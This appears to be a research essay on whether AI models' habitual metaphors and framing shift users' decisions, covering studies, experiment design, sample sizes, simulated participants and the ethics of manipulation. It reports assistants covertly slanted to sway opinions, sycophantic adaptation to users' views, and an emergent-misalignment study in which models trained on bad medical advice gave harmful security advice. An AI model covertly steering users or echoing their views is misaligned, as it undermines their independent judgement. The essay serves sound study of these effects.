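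In Cheng and colleagues' study, reading the models' analyses helped people far more often than it hurt them, and the researchers acknowledge that the rate of harmful changes was modest. They conclude that models "can induce suboptimal decisions in humans through language use alone", but the design doesn't support this, because the experiment that tried to isolate the effect of language had no human participants. None of their tests varied a metaphor.

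### Assistants that shift opinions without arguing

In two studies, writing assistants changed people's views just by suggesting how to continue a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had suggestions from GPT-3 (a model from before ChatGPT), which the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side.

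In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant considered social media good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who didn't, recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) extended this work with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty, and participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. According to Scientific American, this happened even to people who used none of the suggested text. Two measures intended to protect people did not reduce the shift. An earlier version of the research, *Bias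 in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that most participants were unaware of the bias.

Both studies show that an assistant can influence people who don't think it is trying to. But neither measures how much influence a metaphor alone would have, because the assistants' suggestions made substantive points. In the 2023 experiment, independent raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences GPT-3 suggested supported its assigned side. A few metaphorical words would therefore probably have a much smaller effect than the 0.2 from whole arguments. This fits the average effect of 0.04 for word-level framing in human-written political texts.

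In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether framing alone is enough to change people's views. They had 336 people rate their preferred level of US defence spending, from 1 to 8, before and after discussing it with one of three chatbots. Support for spending rose by 0.18 points with a chatbot that favoured more spending, fell by 0.44 with one that favoured less, and fell by 0.25 with a neutral one. The change with the chatbot for higher spending differed clearly from the change with the neutral one, by about 0.4 standard deviations, but the change with the chatbot for lower spending didn't (p = .41).

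Wise and colleagues attribute the changes to moral framing, but their instructions to the chatbots suggest another explanation. They told both slanted chatbots to "persuasively convince" the user and to appeal to fiscal conservatism. The two chatbots argued for different policies, so the experiment mostly measured persuasion. More than a third of the people recruited also dropped out or didn't finish, which could have made the groups less comparable.

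The study's evidence that some people reacted against the chatbot is weak too. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured lower spending, 12 ended up wanting more spending, but so did nine of the 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot.

A recommendation can influence people even with little wording around it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that people were no more likely to follow a chatbot's moral advice when it gave reasons, including when they believed the advice came from a moral advisor. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, character descriptions written by GPT-3.5 strengthened or weakened the gender stereotypes in people's choices, much as unexplained recommendations had in earlier experiments.

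In the case of the user whose colleague took credit for her work, an assistant might describe the dispute as a battle and also tell her to confront him. The advice alone might change her mind, and the change would then be wrongly attributed to the metaphor.

### Whether people adopt a model's words

An assistant's metaphor could persist after the conversation if users began to use it themselves. There is some evidence that people adopt a model's wording in their writing, but little evidence that they keep using it without the model.

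In the experiment on social media posts, people on average wrote 63% of their sentences without help from GPT-3, took 11.5% entirely from its suggestions, and wrote the rest jointly with it. But about one in four people accepted no suggestions, and one in ten let the model write more than three-quarters of the post. Jakesch and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people who wrote with suggestions produced more predictable text and used more standard phrases.

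People can accept a sentence an assistant suggests without adopting its expressions. To find out whether they had adopted them, researchers would have to take the assistant away and see what people wrote next. Word counts from published writing have a similar weakness, because if "delve" becomes more common in articles, authors may have adopted the word or a model may have written the sentence. Unscripted speech would be better evidence that people had adopted a word.

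Shao and colleagues observed people using a model's comparisons in speech, but the use was arranged for the study. In the second part of their research, a physics teacher and a biology teacher taught 12 lessons over a week, using GPT-4o's analogies with one class and teaching another as usual. The teachers edited the analogies to suit their lessons, and some of the model's ideas inspired them to invent new ones.

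In interviews beforehand, however, both teachers had dismissed many of the model's analogies as too complicated or unnecessary. The physics teacher thought that dominoes were a good analogy for a chain reaction but that nothing familiar corresponded to the conversion of mass into energy, so forcing the comparison to cover everything would introduce errors. People with less expertise might be less critical. A patient reading about a treatment for the first time, for example, can't easily tell where a comparison stops being accurate.

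Many people are also unlikely to repeat a metaphor because they soon forget it, as about half of the readers did in the experiments on crime.

### How models respond to metaphors

Users' metaphors may also affect a model's answers. In *Linguistic Framing in Large Language Models*, Flusberg and Holmes (2024) gave models several kinds of framing known to influence people, including figurative language. Only some of the effects appeared in the models, so human results don't reliably predict how a model will react.

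*Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (January 2026) contains the most detailed experiments. It illustrates its argument with crime described as a beast or a virus, but its experiments concern emergent misalignment. Researchers had already used this term for their finding that training a model on harmful advice in one field can make it give harmful advice in others. Hu and colleagues suspected that metaphors help this behaviour spread because they connect one field with another.

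Researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on bad medical advice and then asked it about computer security. They masked the metaphors in one version of the training data and the same number of random words or word fragments in another. With the metaphors masked, 28.8% of answers were seriously harmful, compared with 47.1% with random masking. For a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the figures were much closer, at 35.2% and 37.0%.

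Random masking is an imperfect control because it often removes words such as "the" and "of", while masking metaphors removes words that carry more of the meaning. The model may have learned less from the text with masked metaphors simply because that text contained less to learn.

In another test, the researchers gave models extra training on poetry before training them on harmful advice. For the smaller model, the poetry raised the share of seriously harmful answers about security from 7.0% to 16.4%. When the metaphors in the poems were masked, the share was 12.9%. Metaphors may explain some of the increase, but other features of the poems, or the extra training itself, seem to explain more.

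These experiments changed what the models learned, whereas a user can change only the prompt. In a smaller test closer to that situation, the researchers showed Qwen3-32B examples of good advice to reverse its harmful behaviour, and altered the metaphors in those examples. When they replaced "fitness is a journey, not a two-week sprint" with a comparison to a voyage across the Pacific rather than a harbour cruise, the share of answers in the worst category rose from 20% to 40%. When they changed the body's "warning system" to a "dashboard check engine light", that share fell from 40% to 20%.

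The test suggests that a metaphor in the prompt can matter, but not much more. The results with the original metaphors differed by 20 points between the two cases, as large a difference as either change produced. The researchers had also deliberately trained the model to be harmful, so it may not react as an ordinary assistant would.

Broader evidence suggests that models adapt to a user's stated opinion. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle. Some prompts told the model to support or challenge the user's view. Others only mentioned the view before asking a question, as in "I personally believe that abortion is totally justified. Is abortion totally justified?" The models tended to adapt their answers to the prompt, even on factual questions. A user who writes "I'm at war with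 my colleague" reveals a view of the situation less directly, and a model might go along with that too.

### A possible loop between user and model

These tendencies could reinforce each other. Suppose the user at work first describes the problem neutrally, and the assistant replies that she is in a fight over credit. She then asks, "Should I strike before the project ends?" The assistant treats this as a request for tactics and suggests that she find allies and choose the right moment. By the third message, she may be planning a campaign against someone she had originally only wanted to talk to.

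Researchers have observed parts of this sequence, but not the whole of it with a metaphor:

| Step | Has anyone observed it? |
|---|---|
| The user reasons from the assistant's comparison | Possibly. A few of the pupils whom Shao and colleagues tested may have been misled by what an analogy left out. |
| The user repeats the assistant's wording | In part. Jakesch and colleagues saw people accept suggested sentences, but didn't look at what they wrote later without help. |
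| The model adapts to the user's framing | Yes for stated opinions, as Adas and colleagues found. For metaphors in a prompt, the evidence is one small test. |
| The user's judgement moves further with each exchange | Not for metaphors. |

A user who repeats an assistant's metaphor may do little to keep it going, because the assistant's earlier answers normally stay in the conversation and it can continue the metaphor whatever the user writes. Suppose an assistant extends a battle metaphor in 70% of its second answers when the user doesn't repeat it, and in 80% when the user does. If 20% of users repeat it, the overall share rises only from 70% to 72%. The metaphor could still build up over a long conversation, but mainly because the assistant was repeating itself.

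The best evidence that people and an AI can amplify each other's errors comes from a task without language. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. An AI trained on slightly biased human judgements became biased, and people who then worked with it made more biased judgements. People changed their answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. But this loop depended on training the AI on human judgements, and the AI stated its own judgement each time. A metaphor in a conversation isn't an explicit judgement that the user can accept or reject, so its influence could be weaker or harder to notice.

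## How to test whether an assistant's metaphors change users' decisions

A researcher can test whether an assistant's metaphor changes decisions by giving randomly assigned groups of people the same advice in different words and comparing what they do. Because the assignment is random, a difference between groups that is too large for chance to explain must come from the wording. The hard parts are making the metaphor the only difference in wording and recruiting enough people to detect a small effect.

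### Four versions of one answer

Suppose a researcher has found that an assistant habitually describes failing projects as patients. Participants in the experiment imagine that they manage a late software project and have asked the assistant whether to keep funding it. One group reads this reply:

> This project is a sick patient. It is six months late and has spent 80% of its budget, and three of its five test customers have stopped using it. The team thinks it can fix the main faults in three months. You could fund those three months, or stop now and move the team to other work. With a project this troubled, it's best to decide this week.

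The other groups read the same reply with a different first or last sentence:

| Version | First sentence | Last sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | This project is a sick patient. | With a project this troubled, it's best to decide this week. |
| Ship | This project is a sinking ship. | With a project this troubled, it's best to decide this week. |
| Literal | This project is in serious trouble. | With a project this troubled, it's best to decide this week. |
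| Late patient | This project is in serious trouble. | With a patient this sick, it's best to decide this week. |

The patient version should make people readier to pay for three more months, because people look for the cause of an illness and treat it. The ship version should make them readier to stop, because people leave a sinking ship. The late-patient version tests whether a metaphor loses its effect at the end of an answer, as the 2011 experiments on crime suggested. It opens the same way as the literal version, so any difference between those two groups must come from the last sentence. Simply moving the patient sentence to the end would also have changed how the answer begins.

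All four versions are the same length and give the same facts and options in the same order. None includes a recommendation, because that could change people's minds by itself. A later experiment could add the same recommendation to every version, which would be closer to how assistants usually answer.

Swapping the sentences by hand is safer than asking a language model for four versions. As *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out, models learn which ideas tend to occur together, so an instruction to change one can change others too. A model asked to describe the project as a patient might also make the advice gentler.

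### Checking that only the metaphor differs

People who won't take part in the experiment should check the versions first. Each of them reads one version and answers questions about the facts, such as how late the project is and how much money is left, and about which option the assistant seems to prefer. They also rate how confident, urgent and sympathetic it sounds. If readers of the patient version more often think that the assistant favours funding, the researcher has to decide whether the metaphor implies this or the wording accidentally added a recommendation.

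*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) similarly separated the wording of complaints about banks from their content by rewriting them, and checked the facts independently. It also included complaints with deliberately altered facts to confirm that its measures could detect a real change. Strengthening a complaint raised its score for evidence by 5.6 standard deviations. Weakening one also made it seem less confident and less coherent, so it is difficult to change facts without changing tone. A test of the project advice could include a version in which the team has spent only 40% of the budget. If the raters don't notice that change, their agreement that the other versions match is weak evidence that they do.

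The raters should also say which option suits each metaphor. In the 2014 ratings for the crime experiments, people agreed more about what suited a beast than what suited a virus, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest this is because people also talk of fighting viruses. The patient metaphor could have the same weakness, since doctors sometimes withdraw treatment. If raters are split on whether it suits funding or stopping, the researcher should choose another decision before paying for the main study.

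### The problem with the literal version

Thibodeau and Boroditsky argue that no literal version is neutral. They believe that replacing "beast" with "problem" changes how severe crime sounds, how vivid the sentence is and how much emotion it arouses. Deleting the word doesn't help, because "Crime is ravaging the city" has effects of its own. They didn't measure vividness, so that part of the objection is plausible but untested. Even "horrific problem", which matched the metaphors in severity, sounded much more familiar.

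Ben-Michael and Branson (2026) explain in *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* why researchers can't completely isolate a metaphor's effect. Removing the metaphor always produces a different text, so the same text can't be compared with and without it. They propose specifying which other features matter and comparing texts that are alike in those features. The result is then the effect of the metaphor together with anything the researcher left off the list.

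For the project example, the researcher could match the sentences on length, severity, vividness and familiarity. The researcher could write ten literal opening sentences, from "This project is having difficulties" to "This project is in very serious trouble", and use the one whose ratings are closest to those of the patient sentence. For severity, raters should judge how bad the project's present problems sound, not whether it can recover. Hopelessness is one of the implications of a sinking ship that the study is testing, so matching the sentences on it would remove part of the effect.

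If the match is still poor, another group can read a milder literal version. Suppose support for stopping is one point higher with "in very serious trouble" than with "having difficulties". Severity would then be unlikely to explain a five-point gap between the patient and literal versions, provided the study is large enough to measure the one-point difference precisely.

Vividness is harder to match because a vivid literal sentence usually contains extra facts. Comparing the ship version with the patient version helps. If raters find the two metaphors equally vivid and severe but readers make different choices, vividness and severity can't explain the difference. The study still needs the literal version to show which metaphor caused it.

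Someone deciding whether to make an assistant write plainly may not need such a close match. If the assistant's plain sentences would sound milder, the comparison should include that difference, because users would encounter it too.

### What to measure

A metaphor could change how people see the project without changing what they do about it, so the study should measure several steps towards a decision:

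1. Participants describe the project's problem in their own words.
2. They list everything they might do about it.
3. They type the next question they would ask the assistant.
4. They choose between funding the project and stopping it.

The earlier steps are probably more sensitive, judging by the experiments on politics and crime. The order also matters because once people have seen the two options, researchers can no longer find out which ideas they would have had on their own.

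However, someone who has just written about treating a patient may feel bound to choose an option that fits that metaphor, so the researcher should give the writing tasks to a separate, smaller group and have most participants go straight to the choice. The researcher should also not ask people for their choice before they read the answer. Thibodeau and Boroditsky point out that some would stick to their first choice to seem consistent, and others would change it because they assumed the researcher wanted them to.

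Coders of written answers shouldn't know which version each person read. A phrase like "nurse it back to health" can reveal the version, so a research assistant should first replace such phrases with plain ones. Coders can then record whether the person wants to find a cause, repair something or get out. Repeating the word "patient" doesn't count as evidence that the person reasoned from the metaphor.

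The researcher should publish the coding rules and the main analysis before collecting data. Otherwise the coding can be disputed later, as happened with neighbourhood watch. The original rating of that policy used only 35 raters and had a margin of error of about nine points, so it couldn't reliably show which side the policy belonged on. With 242 raters the margin was under four points. The researcher should leave out any option that raters don't clearly place on one side, and randomize the order of the rest, because Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that people were more likely to choose policies at the top or bottom of a list.

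Afterwards, participants can say what influenced them and then fill in the blank in "This project is a _____". The analysis should include everyone, whether or not they noticed the metaphor. In the 2015 paper, 70% of people who had read "virus" remembered it, compared with 58% of those who had read "beast". Dropping the people who remembered would have removed a larger share of virus readers, so the remaining groups might not have been comparable. A small trial run is also worthwhile because it could catch errors like the programming mistake that kept 135 people in each of the paper's two new experiments from seeing the memory question.

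### How many people it takes

Power is the chance that a study will get a statistically significant result if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the approximate number of people needed in each group as:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by d squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. The table applies the formula to the average effects in the political experiments. The payments are based on ten minutes' work at $8 an hour, the rate Pilli and Nallur paid, and exclude recruitment fees.

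| Effect (d) | Gap if about half choose each option | People per version | People for four versions | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22, concept-level framing | 11 points | 325 | 1,300 | $1,700 |
| 0.11, all metaphors | 5.5 points | 1,298 | 5,192 | $6,900 |
| 0.04, word-level framing | 2 points | 9,812 | 39,248 | $52,000 |

For a choice between two options, *Statistical primer* gives a formula that uses the two percentages directly:

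n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares choosing an option in each group, and p̄ is their average. If the true shares are 61.0% and 53.4%, as in Thibodeau and Boroditsky's choice between patrols and education, p̄ is 0.572. The numerator is then about 3.84 and the denominator is 0.0058, so each group needs 665 people. Their study had about 260 per group, which gave it roughly a 42% chance of detecting a gap of that size. They had planned for 150 to 200 per group because their earlier experiments had found larger effects, which may have been exaggerated.

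The project experiment changes one sentence, so the researcher should plan for an effect closer to 0.04 than to 0.22. If the effect is that small, a small study that finds nothing is very weak evidence that the metaphor has no effect. With 100 people per version, a study would find nothing 94% of the time if the true effect were 0.04, and 95% of the time if there were no effect. Even with 325 people per version, a study would detect an effect of 0.11 only 29% of the time.

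Showing that an effect is too small to matter requires a different test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends deciding in advance on the smallest effect worth caring about, then testing whether the data rule out anything that large. If the limit is 0.11, the 90% confidence interval has to fall entirely between −0.11 and 0.11, so an interval from −0.05 to 0.08 would pass. If the metaphor has no effect, a study would need about 1,400 people per version for an 80% chance of passing, or about 10,700 with a limit of 0.04.

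Some other comparisons need even more people. If the metaphor's effect is 0.11 at the start of the answer and half that at the end, detecting the difference takes about 5,200 people per version. The researcher should name one main comparison beforehand, presumably the patient version against the literal one, and recruit extra people to allow for exclusions. Thibodeau and Boroditsky recruited 650 people for each of their two experiments and analysed data from 526 and 521 of them.

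An easy way to reduce the number of participants needed is to ask them beforehand about something related to the choice, such as how willing they generally are to abandon a project they have paid for. If their answers correlate at 0.5 with the final rating, adjusting for them cuts the required sample by a quarter.

Extra participants can't make up for having only one scenario. The patient metaphor might affect decisions about a late software project but not about a struggling restaurant. If its effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.10, a study of one scenario leaves the average effect uncertain by that much, however many people take part. With 20 scenarios, each written in all four versions, this uncertainty falls to about 0.02. Ben-Michael and Branson describe the trade-off between a few carefully matched texts, which isolate the feature being tested but may not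 represent other texts, and a large natural sample, which is representative but whose texts also differ in other ways.

### Laboratory studies, live products and simulated users

The researcher could run this experiment on paid participants, on a product's real users or on language models that play the part of users.

| | Laboratory study | Live product | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can show | Whether the metaphor changes choices about an invented project | Whether it changes what people with real projects do next in the conversation | Which versions and questions are worth trying on people |
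| Cost | Payments to thousands of people | The company's cooperation and engineering work, and possibly worse advice for some users | Computing, usually cheap |
| Consent | People agree to take part but learn the exact purpose only afterwards | Users may not know that they are in an experiment | None from the simulated users, but perhaps from people whose data went into them |
| Typical errors | Low stakes and careless answers | Unseen decisions, and other changes to the answer | Effects that are too large, absent or reversed |

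Paid participants might now use an AI model to answer. In one part of their research, Pilli and Nallur excluded 63 of 1,256 people for using outside tools. Using AI is a particular problem in the writing tasks, because a description written by another assistant reflects that assistant's habits rather than the participant's thinking.

A live test has real stakes and potentially millions of users, but the company rarely learns whether someone stopped the project. It can see only what the user asks next, and some users never reply. Telling the model to avoid metaphors may also make its answers shorter or colder, and the test would then measure all of those changes together.

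Dilution is a less obvious difficulty. If only one answer in ten about failing projects contains the patient metaphor, removing it leaves the other nine unchanged. An effect of 0.04 among the affected users becomes 0.004 among all of them, and the test needs nearly a million people per group instead of 9,800. To avoid this, the company can generate the usual answer, check it for the metaphor, and, if the metaphor is there, randomly send either that answer or a literal version. Each user should stay in one group throughout, since they may still have the metaphor in mind the next day.

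Consent matters more as the decisions become more serious. A company might reasonably test two wordings of advice about a software project without asking each user, but doing so is much harder to justify for advice about cancer or leaving a partner, especially if the company already suspects that one wording leads to worse choices. It could instead invite users to join a study in which some answers may vary, and explain the details afterwards. Those who accept may differ from other users, but they would still bring their own problems.

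Outside researchers can study a real product by recruiting people to use it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) had participants talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, with randomly assigned topics and either text or voice. A test of metaphors would also have to control the wording of the answers, so outside researchers would probably need to build their own chat page on top of a company's model.

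### How well simulated people reproduce framing effects

A simulated participant is a language model that answers as a particular kind of person, such as a 45-year-old manager. No published study appears to have compared how real and simulated participants respond to the same metaphors. In studies of other kinds of framing, models often reproduce the direction of the effect seen in people but greatly exaggerate its size.

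*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compares how much messages change the views of real people and of people simulated by language models. In an earlier experiment, people read a news-style message about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus, then gave their views on government spending. On average, a message changed views on its own topic by 0.10 standard deviations. When Alibaba's Qwen model played people with matching demographic details, the change was 0.64, and with Google's Gemma it was 0.45. Bang and colleagues then gave each simulated person stable values, a level of interest in politics and some views that differed from their party's. This reduced the effects to between 0.39 and 0.48 for Qwen and 0.31 for Gemma, still at least three times the effect on real people.

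Qwen reproduced the pattern of human effects well, with a correlation of 0.85 across the combinations of message and spending area. Simulation may therefore help to rank messages even when it can't estimate the size of their effects. But a researcher who believed the effect was 0.64 would recruit 39 people per group, although detecting an effect of 0.10 takes about 1,570.

Pilli and Nallur also had models predict the choices of the people in their chatbot experiment. After the easy conversation, the wording of the disease problem had an effect of 0.21 on people's choices and 1.77 on GPT-4.1's predictions, measured in Cohen's h, which compares percentages on a scale similar to d. Given a minimal instruction, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human results on whether there was a significant effect in nine of 12 cases, and the newer GPT-5 in only four. Telling GPT-4.1 to be highly susceptible to bias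 lowered its agreement to seven cases, because its predictions then showed effects that people's choices hadn't. Some of those effects may also have been present in people but too small to detect in groups of about 46.

The framing effect in a simulation can depend on how the researcher sets it up. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B showed almost no framing effect unless the prompt named the experiment. When it did, the effect was 0.62, compared with about 0.50 in people, and giving the model a persona could reverse it. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), the wording of a topic made no significant difference to how real people changed their beliefs, but it did affect some simulated people when the topic was universal basic income or weight-loss drugs.

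Models also respond strongly to wording when they answer for themselves. Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 82 models, and no people, in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. They gave the models two descriptions of a vote in which option A is safe and option B is safe only if enough others choose it. Models chose B 4.3% of the time under one description and 68.8% under the other. Part of that gap may come from a difference in information rather than wording, because only one description explicitly says that people who choose A will survive. Wang and Zhang nevertheless call the two descriptions logically equivalent.

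*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), a review of simulated participants, reports that models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published studies. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If both figures applied to one model, a significant simulated result would be about as likely whether or not people showed the effect, so it would be almost no evidence that they do. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that GPT-4's success rate was only 46% to 63% for results in which one factor changes the effect of another. Simulation is therefore a poor way to find out whether, say, new managers are more easily influenced than experienced ones.

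Even a model that predicts individual choices accurately can give a wrong estimate of a metaphor's effect. Suppose a model is right about nine people in ten, but its only mistakes in the patient group are predicting that people will fund the project when they won't. It would overestimate that group's support for funding by ten percentage points, far more than the metaphor is likely to change it. Hullman and colleagues also warn that models may have memorised well-known experiments. A simulated repeat of the virus and beast study would be especially doubtful because the original study's text and results have been online for years.

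Simulated users can still save money before the main study by revealing confusing questions or helping researchers choose between metaphors. They are less useful for imitating whole conversations. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for realistic behaviour and feedback, compared with 92.7 for people.

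They can also supplement human data in the main study if the researcher corrects for their errors. In simplified form, one such correction is:

corrected effect = simulated effect in a large sample + (human effect − simulated effect for the same people)

Suppose the patient version raises support for funding by 20 points among 10,000 simulated managers. Among 2,000 real people, it raises support by 4 points, whereas the model predicted 19 for them. The corrected estimate is 20 + (4 − 19), or 5 points. Hullman and colleagues say this kind of method can give more precise results for the same money, but the gain depends on how well the model predicts real people and may be modest.

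### Testing repeated exposure

Someone who uses an assistant every day could see the same metaphor hundreds of times. Its effect might grow with repetition, or people might stop noticing it. A test in which people read the metaphor only once can't show which happens.

A test of metaphors could follow the design used in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. Each person used one of five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The researchers varied this trait by adjusting the model's internal activity. They first checked with 297 other people that the versions differed as intended and remained coherent. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later.

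In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap was four points. Over the same month, people became sadder about ending the conversations, and this sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. A one-day study would have overestimated the warmer versions' lasting appeal and missed the growing attachment.

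Participants could bring a work problem to the assistant three times a week for a month. One group would always get answers with the habitual metaphor, a second would get the metaphor only in the first session, and a third would always get literal answers. If the metaphor's influence builds up, the first group should differ more from the literal group in the fourth week than in the first. If one session has a lasting effect, the second group should still differ from the literal group at the end. Further groups could see the metaphor in a quarter or half of their answers, because the effect may not rise steadily with exposure. In Kirk and colleagues' study, for example, moderately warm models were more appealing than very warm ones.

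The versions of the assistant must differ only in their metaphors throughout the study. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared assistants that affirmed, challenged or stayed neutral about users' views over three weeks. All three had the same instructions on tone, format and style, and participants rated them at the end to confirm that they differed as planned. Another group used no AI. A metaphor study could include a similar group to see how people's descriptions of their problems change without an assistant. The researcher would also have to decide whether the assistant remembers earlier conversations. If it does, it may repeat its own metaphors, and the study would also be testing the effect of that repetition.

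Participants could make a decision about a different invented project each week, because they might repeat their earlier answer if the project stayed the same. They should make the last decision without the assistant. If people who have spent a month reading the assistant's descriptions of projects as patients then describe a new project as a patient and want to treat it, they have adopted the metaphor. Testing them again a month later would show whether they keep it.

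Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people in four groups, enough to detect an effect size of about 0.2. Detecting an effect of 0.11 would require about 1,300 people to finish the study in each group. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, 89% of participants finished, so a similar study of metaphors would have to recruit nearly 1,460 per group. It should also report how many people drop out of each group, because if those who dislike the metaphor are more likely to leave, the metaphor will look more persuasive than it is.

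## When influence through metaphor is acceptable, and how to audit for it

Suppose an experiment finds that when an assistant uses a battle metaphor, the share of users who formally complain about a colleague rises from 30% to 33%. That would show that the metaphor influenced users, but people want an adviser to influence their decisions. Whether this influence is wrong depends partly on what counts as manipulation, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can manipulate by accident.

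### Manipulation without a manipulator

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney calls a statement manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly those in which they have the relevant information and enough time to think. The user whose colleague presented her work as his own might have chosen to talk to him quietly if she'd had all the facts and a weekend to think. If so, by this standard, an answer that leads her to file a formal complaint has manipulated her, whether or not anyone planned the wording.

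The best argument for this view is that the assistant's reason for writing "fight" makes no difference to what happens to her next at work. Either way, she has filed a complaint that she wouldn't have filed on reflection. A test of intent may also be unworkable for AI, since people disagree about whether language models have intentions and how to detect them.

However, the definition seems to cover honest mistakes. An assistant that gives someone last year's train times leads her away from the choice she would have made with the right times, but few people would call that manipulation. It is also hard to know what a person would have chosen under better conditions. Researchers can approximate this for groups by giving some readers extra facts and a day to think. If the metaphor's effect disappears among those readers, the metaphor was probably leading people to choices they wouldn't endorse.

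*Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) puts more weight on concealment. It defines manipulation as covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Readers may see a metaphor without noticing its influence, and few readers in the crime experiments named the metaphor as what had swayed them. However, the definition also requires intent, so it excludes a habit that nobody planned.

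Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) gives a fuller account of intent, in which a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator thinks they ought to be. A friend who calls the dispute a fight out of a sincere belief that the colleague is hostile is not manipulating her, even if the belief is wrong. This matches ordinary usage, since calling someone manipulative accuses them of disrespect, and a writer who uses a stock phrase has shown none. On this account, a metaphor habit would be a defect of quality, like putting every answer in bullet points.

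If manipulation required an intent to lead someone astray, a company could stay innocent by never checking. Michael Klenk mostly avoids this problem in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) by replacing that intent with a kind of carelessness. Roughly, Klenk's manipulator wants to have an effect on someone and doesn't care whether the method helps that person see the reasons for it. A developer isn't careless in this sense if it has no cause to suspect its assistant's battle metaphors, but it arguably is if it learns that they increase complaints and keeps them because users enjoy lively prose. An audit can therefore change how we should judge a habit, because the developer can no longer plead ignorance.

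Others start from the fact that every answer needs some wording. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe a cafeteria where the arrangement of the food affects what people eat. The organiser has to arrange it somehow, so may as well help people choose what they would judge to be better for themselves. The same seems true of assistants, since even plain wording can make a dispute sound milder and so affect what the user does. If no wording is neutral, it makes sense to ask which wording serves the user.

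Hausman and Welch (2010), in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, distinguish persuading people with reasons from shaping their choices through flaws in their reasoning. These are different ways to treat someone, even if some influence is unavoidable. The user can check the claim "He may see a complaint as an attack" against what she knows about her colleague, but she has much less to check in the word "fight". A developer that picks "knot" because it reduces complaints is steering people on purpose, in a way that most of them won't notice. It is safer to choose the wording that describes the situation most accurately and to state any recommendation openly.

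Noggle's and Klenk's accounts fit an unplanned habit best, but they only help decide whether to call it manipulation. Even if it isn't, the developer still has to address it, just as a drug manufacturer has to deal with side effects.

### What developers' rules and EU law cover

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, defines manipulation as attempting to influence people "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency" and deception as attempting to create false beliefs. An unplanned habit of using certain metaphors meets neither definition because it doesn't involve attempting to do either.

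Anthropic wants Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, good arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. By that standard, describing a dispute with a colleague as a battle might be acceptable only if the colleague really is hostile. Claude can choose how to frame a painful fact, but it shouldn't deny the fact. If someone's pet has died of a preventable illness, Claude can point out that hindsight makes things look clearer than they were, but it shouldn't pretend that nothing could have been done. Claude can also answer within a framework that is clear from the context, such as when a user asks what a tarot card means. This would probably allow Claude to use a war metaphor with a user who already calls her dispute a war, but not to introduce the comparison itself.

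The passage on autonomy is the most relevant. Anthropic warns that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society, and it wants Claude to avoid making people's views more alike. A habitual metaphor could have the same result, even though it isn't exactly a view. Anthropic also generally holds unrequested behaviour to a higher standard than requested behaviour, and users rarely request metaphors. A habit that steered users would therefore fall short of the constitution's aims, though it wouldn't be manipulation as Anthropic defines it. Anthropic acknowledges on the constitution's web page that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals.

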